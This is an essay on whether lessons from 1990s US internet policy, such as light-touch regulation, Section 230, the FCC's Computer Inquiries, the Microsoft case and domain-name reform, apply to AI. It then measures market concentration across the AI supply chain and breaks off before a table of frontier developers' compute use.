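# Do policy lessons from the early internet apply to a concentrated AI industry?

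## What lessons do people draw from the early internet?

Americans who argue about how to govern artificial intelligence often argue about the internet of the 1990s too. In that decade, private firms turned a research network into a commercial one, the federal government wrote few rules for them, and American companies came to lead the world market. People dispute whether the light rules caused that success, and whether today's AI industry resembles the early internet closely enough for the answer to matter.

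A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI, often counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers the model learned in training), so that others can run and modify it without the developer's permission. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access through an online interface, so they can raise the price, change the product or cut a customer off.

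AI is easy to compare with the early internet. Both technologies have uses that nobody can list in advance, and both have developed faster than legislatures could respond. Some of the same companies are involved, such as Google, which began as a small firm on the open internet and now trains frontier models. Many of the people now writing AI policy also remember the 1990s.

### The 1997 framework

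The founding text of light-touch regulation is the *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton White House published in July 1997. Light-touch regulation lets private firms lead and limits government to a few general rules, which usually apply after harm occurs. Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to President Clinton, led the work. The framework was executive policy, not a statute, but Clinton ordered the heads of departments and agencies to follow its five principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

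1. *The private sector should lead.* The administration granted that government had helped to finance the internet's early development, but it credited private firms with the expansion. It expected innovation and lower prices from a market and not from "an environment that operates as a regulated industry". Governments should therefore encourage self-regulation, and where the industry needed common standards, private bodies should organise them if possible.

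2. *Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.* Unnecessary rules would shrink the supply of products and raise their cost. The administration also made an argument about speed: business models had to change so quickly that a regulation would probably be out of date on the day it took effect, especially if it named a particular technology. It objected to new taxes and tariffs too.

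3. *Where government has to act, it should support a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment".* The administration wanted contract law to do most of the work. It still gave a list of good reasons for government to intervene, longer than the framework's reputation would suggest. Ensuring competition came first. Protecting intellectual property and privacy, preventing fraud and settling disputes were also on it.

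4. *Governments should recognise the unique qualities of the internet.* The administration attributed the internet's success in part to "its decentralized nature" and to its tradition of bottom-up governance. Governments should not assume that sixty years of rules for telephones, radio and television fitted such a network, and they should revise or drop old laws that got in its way.

5. *Governments should facilitate electronic commerce on a global basis.* Buyers and sellers should meet consistent legal principles across state and national borders, and no country should put tariffs on what sellers deliver online.

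In 1997, the administration based its restraint on how it saw the market. It observed that entrepreneurs could start businesses online with less up-front investment than before, and it wanted "widespread competition and increased consumer choice" to define the new marketplace. For electronic payments, it preferred to monitor experiments case by case in the near term. But it conceded that in the longer term the market and self-regulation might not be enough, and that government might have to step in to keep payment systems sound and protect consumers.

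### Section 230

Congress had already decided who is legally responsible for what people post online. Under the central clause of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Clinton signed on 8 February 1996 as part of a larger telecommunications law, no provider or user of an online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided (*47 USCS § 230*). While a newspaper is liable for a libellous letter that it prints, a website is not liable for a visitor's libellous comment, although the visitor is.

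Congress wanted Section 230 to encourage moderation as well as growth. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it policed its message boards, so a company that removed some posts risked liability for the rest. The section's official heading is *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, and its second clause protects services that take material down in good faith. Courts then read the immunity broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) a federal appeals court held the company immune even though the plaintiff had notified it of the false posts. The immunity does not cover information that a service is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing, and this limit matters for AI.

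### Restraint and immunity

People now draw four lessons from this period:

- Let firms lead, and regulate late.
- Shield intermediaries from liability for what their users do.
- Keep the network open to newcomers, by rule if necessary.
- Do not wait too long, because waiting lets dominant firms form.

The R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024) makes the fullest case for letting firms lead. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, credits 1990s policies with a digital economy that in 2022 accounted for $2.6 trillion of value added, about a tenth of US GDP, and 8.9 million jobs. It counts 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies as American and blames regulation for the shortage of European ones. It wants the same default for AI. Opponents of a new system would have to show why it must not go forward, and developers would not need a government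 license to build or release one.

A common lesson is that policymakers can't know how a new technology will develop. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, compares presuming to know where AI is headed in 2026 with presuming to know where the internet was headed in 1996. Juan Londono, a Cato scholar, rejects the idea that hands-off internet policy was a mistake, and argues in the Washington Examiner that no regulator thirty years ago foresaw the online shops and small businesses that followed. That goes too far, since the Clinton administration predicted in its 1997 framework that people would shop online from their living rooms. *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* (2024), by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls for "minimally viable regulation", which means starting with the simplest rule that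 meets a specific goal and adjusting it as results come in.

The rest of the reasoning is about the cost of entry. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The high price of regulating AI*, credits Section 230 and a general reluctance to require approval before new services launched with lowering fixed costs, so that firms could find out what customers valued before regulatory procedures stopped them. Adam Thierer of R Street adds that small firms struggle most with compliance paperwork. In testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) said that digital technology had flourished because lawmakers let it be "born free".

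The lesson depends on firms being able to enter the market cheaply. If many firms can try out ideas, rivals and customers expose the bad ones, and no regulator has to choose the good ones beforehand. The lesson also depends on harms being small or reversible enough for a court to remedy later, as when a shopper loses money to a fraudulent website.

The growth figures show that light regulation was compatible with enormous success. They are weaker evidence that it caused the success, since the United States also had deep venture capital and a large single market with one main language. Thierer testified in favor of one national rulebook, saying that AI systems, like other digital markets, "exhibit strong economies of scale and network effects". That is a fair reason to avoid fifty rulebooks, but it is also the textbook explanation of why some markets end up with very few sellers, unlike the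 market the Clinton administration described.

In March 2026 the Trump administration recommended both restraint and immunity to Congress in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework followed an executive order of December 2025 and, unlike earlier White House documents on AI, explicitly asked Congress to legislate, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The administration asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. It also asked Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and said that states should not regulate AI development at all. States would keep their zoning powers and general laws against fraud, among other things.

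R Street's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* endorsed the plan as a "try-first" policy, in contrast with Europe's "regulate-first" one. In support, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that the country learned from earlier digital technologies how costly and confusing a patchwork of state rules is.

The 2026 recommendations differ from the 1997 framework in places. The Clinton administration mostly asked states to agree among themselves, for example by adopting a uniform commercial law and coordinating their taxes, while the Trump administration wants Congress to overrule them. The Clinton administration also listed competition first among its reasons to intervene, but the 2026 recommendations include no measure on competition among AI firms.

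Congress has not fully sided with the White House. A bipartisan House draft in June would preempt state AI laws, but only for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). AI bills were still in committee in December, with a new Congress due in January (Newsweek, 2026, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*).

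Defenders of a liability shield argue that whoever does the harm should answer for it, and that a young company hosting thousands of strangers' posts could not otherwise survive the lawsuits. The White House applies this reasoning to AI, saying that states should not be able to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". In GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates*, Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, describes both Section 230 and the White House framework as shields. Elluru puts the framework "upstream" because it would stop government agencies from dictating content, whereas Section 230 stopped private parties from suing. That distinction fits the part of the framework on free speech, but the clause on third parties is much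 closer to Section 230.

A shield like this is reasonable if the company mainly carries what other people say and do, the victim can find and sue the person responsible, and the company is small enough that lawsuits threaten its existence. Jovan Kurbalija, the director of DiploFoundation, a non-profit that works on digital diplomacy, accepts that the immunity protected a young industry and helped the internet grow. CircleID's *Thirty Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance* argues that the industry is now worth trillions of dollars but keeps the immunity of a garage start-up, while car makers have to issue recalls and drug companies pay for the damage their products do.

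Kurbalija also argues that Section 230 already protects the companies behind large language models. The statute gives some reason to doubt this. A chatbot composes its answers, so its developer looks less like the owner of a message board and more like a party that helped create the information. If courts take that view, Section 230 will cover much less of the AI industry than Kurbalija fears, though a new law could extend it.

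### Openness and delay

Even Rinehart, who misses the 1997 consensus, says it ended partly because "tech became big". Critics of the large platforms start from that growth. The most persistent of them is Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of telephone and broadcasting networks, who now writes for the Brookings Institution.

Wheeler agrees with R Street that cheap entry made the early internet inventive, but R Street attributes that cheap entry to an absence of rules, while Wheeler attributes it partly to regulation. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Wheeler argues that Google and Facebook beat established rivals because open standards let them build better products and open networks let them reach users unhindered. Some of that openness came from telephone companies' longstanding duty to give nondiscriminatory access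 to their lines. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* argues that this duty mattered more than anyone expected once researchers began linking computers.

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) apply the argument to software firms that depend on AI model providers. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, they describe firms that pay Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for access to a model and then find the same company selling a rival product. In Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), Wheeler says data and compute are bottlenecks too, and wants nondiscriminatory access to models, data and compute.

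The lesson about openness holds where newcomers must pass through a bottleneck whose owner gains by excluding them, and where the owner can share access safely and at a reasonable cost. A telephone company could connect almost any caller without much danger to others. Wheeler makes an exception for national security and safety, and how far the lesson applies to the most capable AI models depends heavily on how broad that exception is.

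Wheeler also draws a lesson about delay. Once the upstarts had grown, he argues, they closed their own systems and bought other companies, while the public suffered from lost privacy and misinformation. He told a gathering at the European Parliament in January 2026, "If we wait until dominance is complete, the debate will be over". A month earlier, other Brookings scholars had warned Congress that AI could repeat the internet's consolidation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

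Delay can also leave a government without the information it needs to act. Luca Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that social media companies began letting outside researchers see internal data around 2017. No US law required this, so the companies could end the access whenever they liked.

This argument holds only if dominance sustains itself once it exists. If the leading firms would lose their position within a few years anyway, regulators could wait with little harm and learn a good deal. Early intervention must also be capable of working, and here Cato's doubt about foresight is a strong objection. A government may rightly expect a market to grow, as the Clinton administration did with online shopping, and still be unable to identify the bottleneck that will matter in it. By Wheeler's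 own account, "scale won" even though Congress wrote the 1996 Telecommunications Act to bring competition to telephone and cable markets and the FCC followed it with more than a hundred rulemakings and other actions.

Still, the light-touch tradition includes an argument for acting early. In 1997 the Clinton White House wanted a quick promise of a tariff-free internet, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". Wheeler has the same worry about companies that the White House had about governments.

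All four lessons are therefore conditional, and each applies to AI only if its condition holds there. That may vary across the industry. A small firm can cheaply build an application on somebody else's model, much as an entrepreneur could open an online shop in 1997, but training a frontier model is extremely expensive. Even where a condition fails, the opposite policy isn't necessarily right. If entry is expensive and some harms are irreversible, the case for regulating late is weaker, but anyone proposing licences or open-access rules still has to show that those would work.

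## Who controlled the internet of the 1990s?

All four lessons assume that the early internet was an open market that almost anyone could enter, which was true of some parts of the network but not others. A household that went online in 1998 needed a computer with an operating system and a browser, a telephone line, and an access provider to dial into. Long-distance networks called backbones carried the data, and machines called routers chose its path. A naming system turned an address such as gao.gov into a number that computers could use. Thousands of firms competed to provide access, but most of the other parts had one main seller or a handful.

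| Layer | Sellers in the late 1990s | Main public rules |
|---|---|---|
| Local telephone lines | One incumbent in most places | Price regulation and a duty to serve all comers; a duty to share from 1996 |
| Dial-up access | Thousands of firms, with AOL far ahead | Almost none |
| Backbones | A few national networks | Merger review |
| Routers | Cisco far ahead | None specific to the industry |
| PC operating systems | Microsoft | Antitrust law |
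| Domain names | Network Solutions, alone until 1999 | A government agreement |

Nobody owned or sold the Internet Protocol, an essential part of the internet that gives different networks a common format for exchanging data. Oxman (1999), in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, pointed out that nobody licensed the protocol or restricted its use.

### Telephone lines and access providers

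Local telephone service was a regulated monopoly in most of the country. In 1982 AT&T agreed to settle an antitrust suit by giving up its local networks, which went to regional companies known as the "Bells". The Bells were common carriers, so they had to publish their prices and could not unreasonably refuse or favour any customer. About 94% of American homes had a telephone in 1998, partly because subsidies kept rural and low-income service cheap. The local line was a *chokepoint* for anyone selling internet access, meaning a supplier or step that others cannot do without, so whoever controls it can withhold it from them.

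Access had once been concentrated too. Roger Cochetti, who ran internet policy for IBM from 1994 to 2000, recalls in *I helped write the rules for the internet in the 1990s* (The Hill) that closed subscription services such as AOL, Prodigy and CompuServe dominated public computer networks until the mid-1990s. Then small providers multiplied. Werbach (1997), in *Digital Tornado*, put their number at about 3,000 in the United States, and two years later Oxman put it at more than 6,000. AOL was still by far the largest, with over 18 million members worldwide, but millions of Americans used smaller firms, some with only a few hundred customers.

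These firms also operated outside the big cities. Downes and Greenstein, in *Universal Access and Local Commercial Internet Markets*, mapped 40,000 local dial-in numbers in autumn 1997 and found that more than 92% of Americans had easy access to a competitive market. A new provider bought ordinary business telephone lines, connected them to a bank of modems and paid a larger network for a link to the rest of the internet. According to *Understanding Why Universal Service Obligations May Be Unnecessary*, the thresholds for entry were "remarkably low" in autumn 1998, when government subsidy was minimal.

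### The Computer Inquiries

Access providers could start so cheaply because the telephone companies had to sell to them on fair terms. The FCC had worked out those terms in a series of proceedings called the Computer Inquiries, the first of which it opened in 1966, three years before researchers linked the first computers of the network that became the internet.

The FCC decided not to treat firms that processed data over telephone lines as common carriers, because it saw plenty of such firms and "no natural or economic barriers to free entry" into their market. It did decide to restrict telephone companies that wanted to sell data processing, because it expected two kinds of abuse. A telephone company could give competitors worse or more expensive lines than it gave its own data business, and it could subsidise that business with money from its monopoly. In its final decision of 1971, the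 FCC therefore required telephone companies to put data processing into a separate affiliate and to treat the affiliate and its competitors equally, including in how quickly they installed lines and how well they maintained them.

In its second inquiry, decided in 1980, the FCC drew the boundary by type of service. A *basic* service only moves information, as a telephone call does. An *enhanced* service also stores or processes it, as voicemail does. Internet access later counted as an enhanced service. The FCC regulated basic services but not enhanced ones.

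In its third Computer Inquiry, the Federal Communications Commission let telephone companies run basic and enhanced services inside one company under accounting rules, although a federal appeals court later told the commission to justify that change better. The companies still had to sell basic transmission separately, at published rates, to anyone offering an enhanced service.

The FCC left data firms alone because their market was open, but it put duties on telephone companies, whose market was not.

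Other FCC decisions brought down the cost of going online. In 1968, in a dispute over a device called the Carterfone, the FCC ruled that AT&T could not stop customers from attaching another company's equipment to the network if the equipment did no harm. The FCC turned this ruling into general rules in 1975, which let people plug in any approved modem without asking the telephone company. In 1983 it exempted enhanced services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to use local networks. Access providers paid ordinary business line rates instead, so they could offer households unlimited use for about $20 a month.

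### The 1996 Telecommunications Act

The Computer Inquiries made the local telephone monopolies serve others fairly. Congress tried to end those monopolies in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which also contained Section 230.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required all carriers to interconnect their networks and put heavier duties on the incumbent local companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Local Telephone Competition* describes three ways for a rival to enter the local market: reselling the incumbent's retail service, leasing parts of its network (known as unbundled network elements), or building its own lines. As an incentive, the Act let each Bell company sell long-distance service to its local customers once the FCC was satisfied that it had opened its network.

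Competition in local phone service came slowly. According to the FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* figures, rivals had 4.3% of local lines in December 1999 and 6.0% six months later. At the end of 2004, the FCC counted 32.9 million rival lines and 145.1 million incumbent lines, so rivals had about 18%, close to their peak. After losing in court that year, the FCC stopped requiring incumbents to lease the switching equipment on which many rivals depended. The FCC's count for the end of 2007 still put the rivals' share at about 18%. By then the incumbents had lost another 15 million lines, but Americans had 249.2 million mobile subscriptions, and the two largest mobile carriers were offshoots of the Bells.

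Rewarding the Bells for opening their networks seems to have had some effect. In the year after the FCC let Verizon sell long-distance service in New York, rivals' lines there rose from 1.2 million to 2.8 million, and the FCC calculated that rivals' market share there was more than double the national average. But the FCC gave permission only where a Bell had already opened its network, so competition was partly a cause of the permission as well as a result.

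The 1996 Act cannot explain the early growth of internet access providers. Thousands of them were in business before competitors to the established phone companies had even 5% of local phone lines. The access providers relied far more on the phone companies' older duty to serve everyone than on the network sharing that Congress ordered in 1996.

### Backbones and the MCI WorldCom merger

The federal government paid for the internet's main backbone until 1995, when private companies took over. In *Network Effects in Telecommunications Mergers* (1999), Constance Robinson, who was in charge of merger enforcement at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, explained how these companies exchanged traffic. Large networks usually *peered*, meaning each accepted traffic for its own customers from the other without charge. Small networks increasingly had to buy *transit*, paying a large backbone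 to carry their traffic to the rest of the internet. The FCC treated backbones as unregulated information services and left these terms to private contracts.

Private bargaining worked because the largest networks were roughly equal. If one gave its rivals poor connections, its own customers lost service too and might leave. In October 1997, however, WorldCom, owner of the backbone UUNET, announced that it would buy MCI, which owned another top backbone.

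The Justice Department feared that the merger would destroy this balance. It estimated the merged company's share of internet connections at between 40% and 75%, depending on the measure. The companies put it at 20%, which Robinson rejected because the figure included unrelated revenue and counted some revenue twice. With so many customers on its own network, the merged firm could charge its former peers for connections, or let the connections become congested. Customers would then have moved to the network that reached the most people without trouble. Economists call it *tipping* when a larger network keeps attracting customers because of its size, until one firm dominates.

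MCI first tried to satisfy regulators by selling only its backbone, for $625 million, to the British company Cable & Wireless, according to InternetNews' *MCI, WorldCom Merger Gets Green Light from DoJ* (1998). The European Commission, which was also reviewing the merger with WorldCom, pressed MCI to sell more, according to CBS News' *Justice OKs MCI-WorldCom Merger*. In July 1998 MCI agreed to sell its whole internet business to Cable & Wireless for about $1.75 billion, which the Justice Department (1998) called the largest divestiture in merger history. Cable & Wireless received the customer contracts and the staff it needed to run them, and WorldCom promised not to end its peering agreement with the business for five years.

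The handover went badly enough that Cable & Wireless took legal action, and MCI WorldCom (2000) paid it $200 million to settle. The remedy also left a later monopoly possible. Robinson thought that if the market did tip one day, it should be because MCI WorldCom had out-competed the other networks, not because it had bought their customers. The market did not tip, but WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud, so its later history is a poor test of the remedy.

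No comparable intervention took place in the router market, where Cisco was the dominant supplier. Routers from different makers had to handle the same public protocols, so a network operator could replace one company's machine with another's. Juniper Networks began selling large routers in 1998 and soon took a substantial part of that market from Cisco.

### United States v. Microsoft

Microsoft had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs, and more than 80% even with Apple's Macintosh system included. The D.C. Circuit explained in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) why a better product might not displace Windows. People bought Windows because it ran more than 70,000 applications, and developers wrote for Windows because people had it. IBM's competing system, OS/2, supported about 2,500 applications at its peak, and IBM's trouble attracting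 more developers seriously held it back.

Web browsers threatened this arrangement. Applications rely on routines in the operating system for ordinary tasks, such as drawing a box on the screen, so a program written for Windows will not run on another system without expensive changes. Netscape's browser, Navigator, ran on several operating systems and offered developers some routines of its own. If developers used these instead, their programs would run on any computer with Navigator, and buyers would have less reason to insist on Windows. Lawyers in the case called such software *middleware*. Navigator was far from replacing Windows, and the case was about whether Microsoft had illegally stopped it from becoming a threat.

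The Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1994 over its licensing terms and settled. In May 1998 it sued again, joined by a group of states, and brought four claims under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law.

| Claim against Microsoft | Trial court, 2000 | Appeals court, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| It illegally maintained its operating-system monopoly | Liable | Upheld in part |
| It tried to monopolise the browser market | Liable | Reversed |
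| It illegally tied its browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows | Liable | Returned to the trial court |
| It made illegal exclusive contracts | Not liable | Not appealed |

The upheld claim covered Microsoft's use of contracts to stop PC makers from supporting rival middleware, its restrictions that kept PC makers and consumers from removing its own middleware, and its deals with software developers that shut competitors out.

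The trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into an operating-system company and an applications company. The appeals judges threw out the order because some of the findings behind it had not survived the appeal, and because the trial judge had refused to hold a hearing on disputed facts about the remedy and had given secret interviews to journalists during the case. Under the eventual settlement, Microsoft had to share its programming interfaces with outside companies and could not retaliate against PC makers that considered selling competing software, according to Silicon UK's *The Book Is Closed On Microsoft/DOJ Antitrust Case*. A technical committee helped enforce the terms, which took effect in 2002.

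The terms expired in May 2011, and the Justice Department declared them a success (*Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12*, 2011). It said nearly every market for desktop middleware, including browsers, was more competitive than in 2002, and it partly credited the judgment for the rise of cloud computing and mobile devices. The department was assessing its own work, however. Bert Foer, president of the American Antitrust Institute, called the remedy a "slap on the wrist" and noted that Windows still ran on around 90% of personal computers (Wells Drew).

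These assessments are compatible. The remedy protected software that ran on top of Windows and left the Windows monopoly in place. It also came late, as the appeals judges had feared when they wrote that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". By the time of the ruling, AOL had bought Netscape and Microsoft had won the browser market. It is harder to establish whether the case discouraged Microsoft from blocking later web companies, because nobody can observe how Microsoft would have behaved without it.

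### Domain names

The government created the monopoly on registering domain names. The National Science Foundation's *Network Information Services Manager(s) for NSFNET and the NREN* (1993), an agreement worth about $4.2 million, gave the company Network Solutions the job from January 1993 until September 1998. It seemed a minor clerical task at first, when people registered about 400 new names a month. In September 1995, the National Science Foundation (1995) expected more than 20,000 a month by the end of the year, most of them for businesses.

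The National Science Foundation stopped paying for domain name registrations and let Network Solutions charge $50 a year. Customers paid for two years in advance, and $30 of each $100 went to a government-run fund, according to InternetNews' *Justices Side with Network Solutions*. Nine companies sued, arguing that the fee was an unauthorised tax and that Network Solutions had broken antitrust law, but they lost.

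According to GAO's *Department of Commerce* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, criticism of Network Solutions' sole control began with the fees. In a directive accompanying the 1997 framework, President Clinton told the Commerce Department to help make the naming system "private and competitive". In November 1998 the department reached an agreement with a new non-profit corporation, ICANN, to prepare the move to private management. Harmon's *Monopoly Ending* (1999) reported that on 26 April 1999 Network Solutions would lose its exclusive hold on registering .com, .net and .org names. According to Living Internet, ICANN had accredited several dozen competitors by the end of that year, but each still had to pay Network Solutions for maintaining the central database.

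Even at the height of light-touch policy, the US Commerce Department kept the final say over the master root server, the computer at the top of the internet's naming system. Congress had never passed a law that put any agency in charge of the server, and the department controlled it through an agreement with one company.

The government opened name registration to competition, and many companies now offer it, but the database service they all need remains a monopoly. VeriSign bought Network Solutions in 2000 and still runs .com. The American Economic Liberties Project's *A Call for .Com-petition* calculated in 2024 that annual increases of 7% would take the price of a .com name to $13.45, about 71% above its level before 2018. The group campaigns against monopolies, and its claim that the price is more than three times a fair one relies on its own estimate of costs.

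### Two explanations of the boom

People who credit light regulation focus on the upper layers of the network. Werbach, then an FCC lawyer, considered limited government intervention "a major reason" for the internet's rapid growth in the United States. Twenty years later Ajit Pai, as FCC chairman, praised the decision not to apply telephone rules from the 1930s to internet providers. The Benton Institute's *What the World Wide Web of the 1990s can teach us* contrasts Pai's account with that of Gene Kimmelman, the president of the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Kimmelman focused on the telephone network underneath, where policymakers were opening a monopoly to competition. He said this "required substantial government intervention".

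Both were describing the same policy but disagreed over which half of it mattered more. Oxman named it "unregulation", but thought the internet probably could not have developed if the FCC had not given people the right to connect modems. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, concludes that the FCC may not have invented the internet but "certainly contributed" to its success.

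FCC policy does not explain the timing of the internet boom. The agency had left data firms unregulated since 1971, and its main rules for telephone companies were in place by 1983. The boom came a decade later, after Congress allowed commercial traffic on the National Science Foundation's network in 1992 and the first commercial web browser appeared in 1993. At most, the FCC's policies let the boom happen once the technology was ready.

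Britain offers a better test. British access providers, like American ones, could charge a flat monthly fee, but their customers also paid the telephone company for every minute of the local call. A one-megabit-per-second leased line could cost $64,000 a year, tens of thousands of dollars more than in the United States. Oxman blames these prices for much lower internet use in Britain and similar European countries, and reports that American access providers earned over $15 billion in 1998, against $4 billion for all of Europe. Other differences between the countries also affected use, so telephone prices can't explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison suggests that freedom for access providers was not enough to make internet use widespread when the lines they relied on were expensive.

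Part of this evidence supports light regulation, because the FCC kept American internet access cheap by exempting providers from a charge. But the exemption was valuable only because providers could buy a regulated line at an ordinary business rate.

Households' move to faster connections is more telling. In early 1999 the FCC twice decided not to regulate internet service over cable television lines, so cable companies did not have to carry rival access providers. Investment came quickly, and the number of cable modems roughly doubled to nearly a million in the first half of that year. Under President George W. Bush, the FCC also let companies keep sole control of the broadband networks they built. Pai counted this among the successes to repeat.

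No rules like the old telephone ones gave dial-up providers access to these lines, and most of the providers disappeared. Brookings notes that local cable operators have since merged into a couple of national companies. Access was the most crowded layer of the internet in 1998, but it became concentrated when it moved to lines that owners did not have to share. This is good evidence that the rules on telephone companies, and not just the absence of rules on providers, had kept so many firms in business. It does not settle whether sharing would have given Americans better broadband, since owners who had to share might have built less.

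Elsewhere, policymakers left concentration alone, with mixed results. Cisco met a serious challenger because any company could build a router that worked with everyone else's. VeriSign has met none in .com, because every .com name has to go through its database. Policymakers also missed some concentration because it did not exist yet. Cochetti says that the people who wrote the rules expected many small websites, which users would find through search engines, and that few if any of them foresaw a handful of companies serving billions of people.

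## How concentrated is frontier AI at each layer?

In the late 1990s, a household could choose among thousands of internet access providers, but every .com name came from one company. Concentration varies as widely across the *AI supply chain*, the sequence of markets, or *layers*, behind an AI model. These layers run from minerals and chipmaking tools through chips and cloud computing to data, models and applications. Public debate tends to focus on model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, although several of the layers that supply them have fewer sellers.

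### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Economists compare markets like these with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each seller's percentage share of the market and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Three equal firms have 33.33% each, so their market has a score of 3 × 33.33², or about 3,333. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a single seller scores 100² = 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. If one firm has 70% of a market and three others have 10% each, the score is 5,200, more than twice the 2,500 that four equal firms would score.

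Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, so a market at 5,200 is about as concentrated as one with two equal-sized firms. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which is equivalent to between five and six equal-sized firms. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500.

A high concentration score does not prove that a firm can overcharge, since the firm may have won its share by making a better product. The score also depends on how the analyst defines the market. For example, economists have found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. A market is best defined to include the products that buyers could easily substitute for one another, and people disagree about which products those are at some AI layers.

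### Chips and the machines that make them

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored most of the AI supply chain on this scale, with figures as of July 2026. The last column below is 10,000 divided by the score.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest developer) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
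| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | about 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 | 1.4 or fewer |
| Advanced packaging | about 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

An *AI accelerator* is a specialised chip, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, on which developers train and run AI models. Nvidia designs its chips but pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. To print the smallest circuits onto silicon, a chipmaker needs an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and the memory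 into one device.

Most of these scores are hard to dispute. The packaging score is 90 squared, or 8,100, because Akimitsu does not square the shares of small sellers that a source lumps together. If a single rival did the other 10% of the work, the true score would be 8,200. The market boundary also matters little, since a chipmaker that cannot get an ASML machine has no other supplier.

Concentration is harder to measure for accelerators. Akimitsu takes Nvidia's 86% share from analysts whom the paper does not name and calculates no HHI, but a market where one firm holds 86% has an HHI of at least 7,396. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates that Nvidia's chips supply a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power. The gap probably comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Outsiders have mostly rented these chips through the companies'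 clouds, so a count of chip sales would miss many of them. Epoch estimates that Google's chips supply roughly a fifth of the world's AI computing power. Epoch's shares give an HHI of about 4,000, still more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

The higher figure is more realistic for many buyers because of software. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, and the company estimated in 2023 that four million developers used it, according to the US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). A developer with years of CUDA code can rent Google's chips, but has to adapt the code first. Software developers in the 1990s faced a similar obstacle if they wanted to leave Windows.

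*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reaches the same ranking by counting business relationships between companies instead of sales. Compute and hardware have the highest score, equivalent to 540 on the usual scale, followed by models at 360. These scores are low because a small contract counts as much as a huge one, and the paper notes that revenue shares would probably produce higher scores. It also finds that concentration is rising even as more companies join the industry.

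### Who owns the computing power

The cloud score of 1,410 is based on revenue from all cloud services, including ordinary websites and company databases. Cloud firms could in principle control the machines that matter for AI much more tightly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) provides a check by estimating who owns the world's leading AI chips. It measures them in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 accelerator.

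Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total. Together with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, it held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The five would contribute about 1,150 points to the HHI if the other four had equal holdings, or about 1,400 if one of the four were as large as Google and the other three had equal holdings. Smaller owners would add little, so the HHI for compute ownership is probably close to the cloud score and below the official threshold.

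Still, ownership is getting more concentrated, and the same few companies are the dominant buyers. Epoch AI reports, based on Nvidia's disclosures, that the company's four or five largest customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. These buyers are large enough to design their own chips, which puts some pressure on Nvidia that a small firm could not exert.

A *frontier developer*, meaning a company that trains frontier models, need not own its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the compute that five leading developers used in December 2025:

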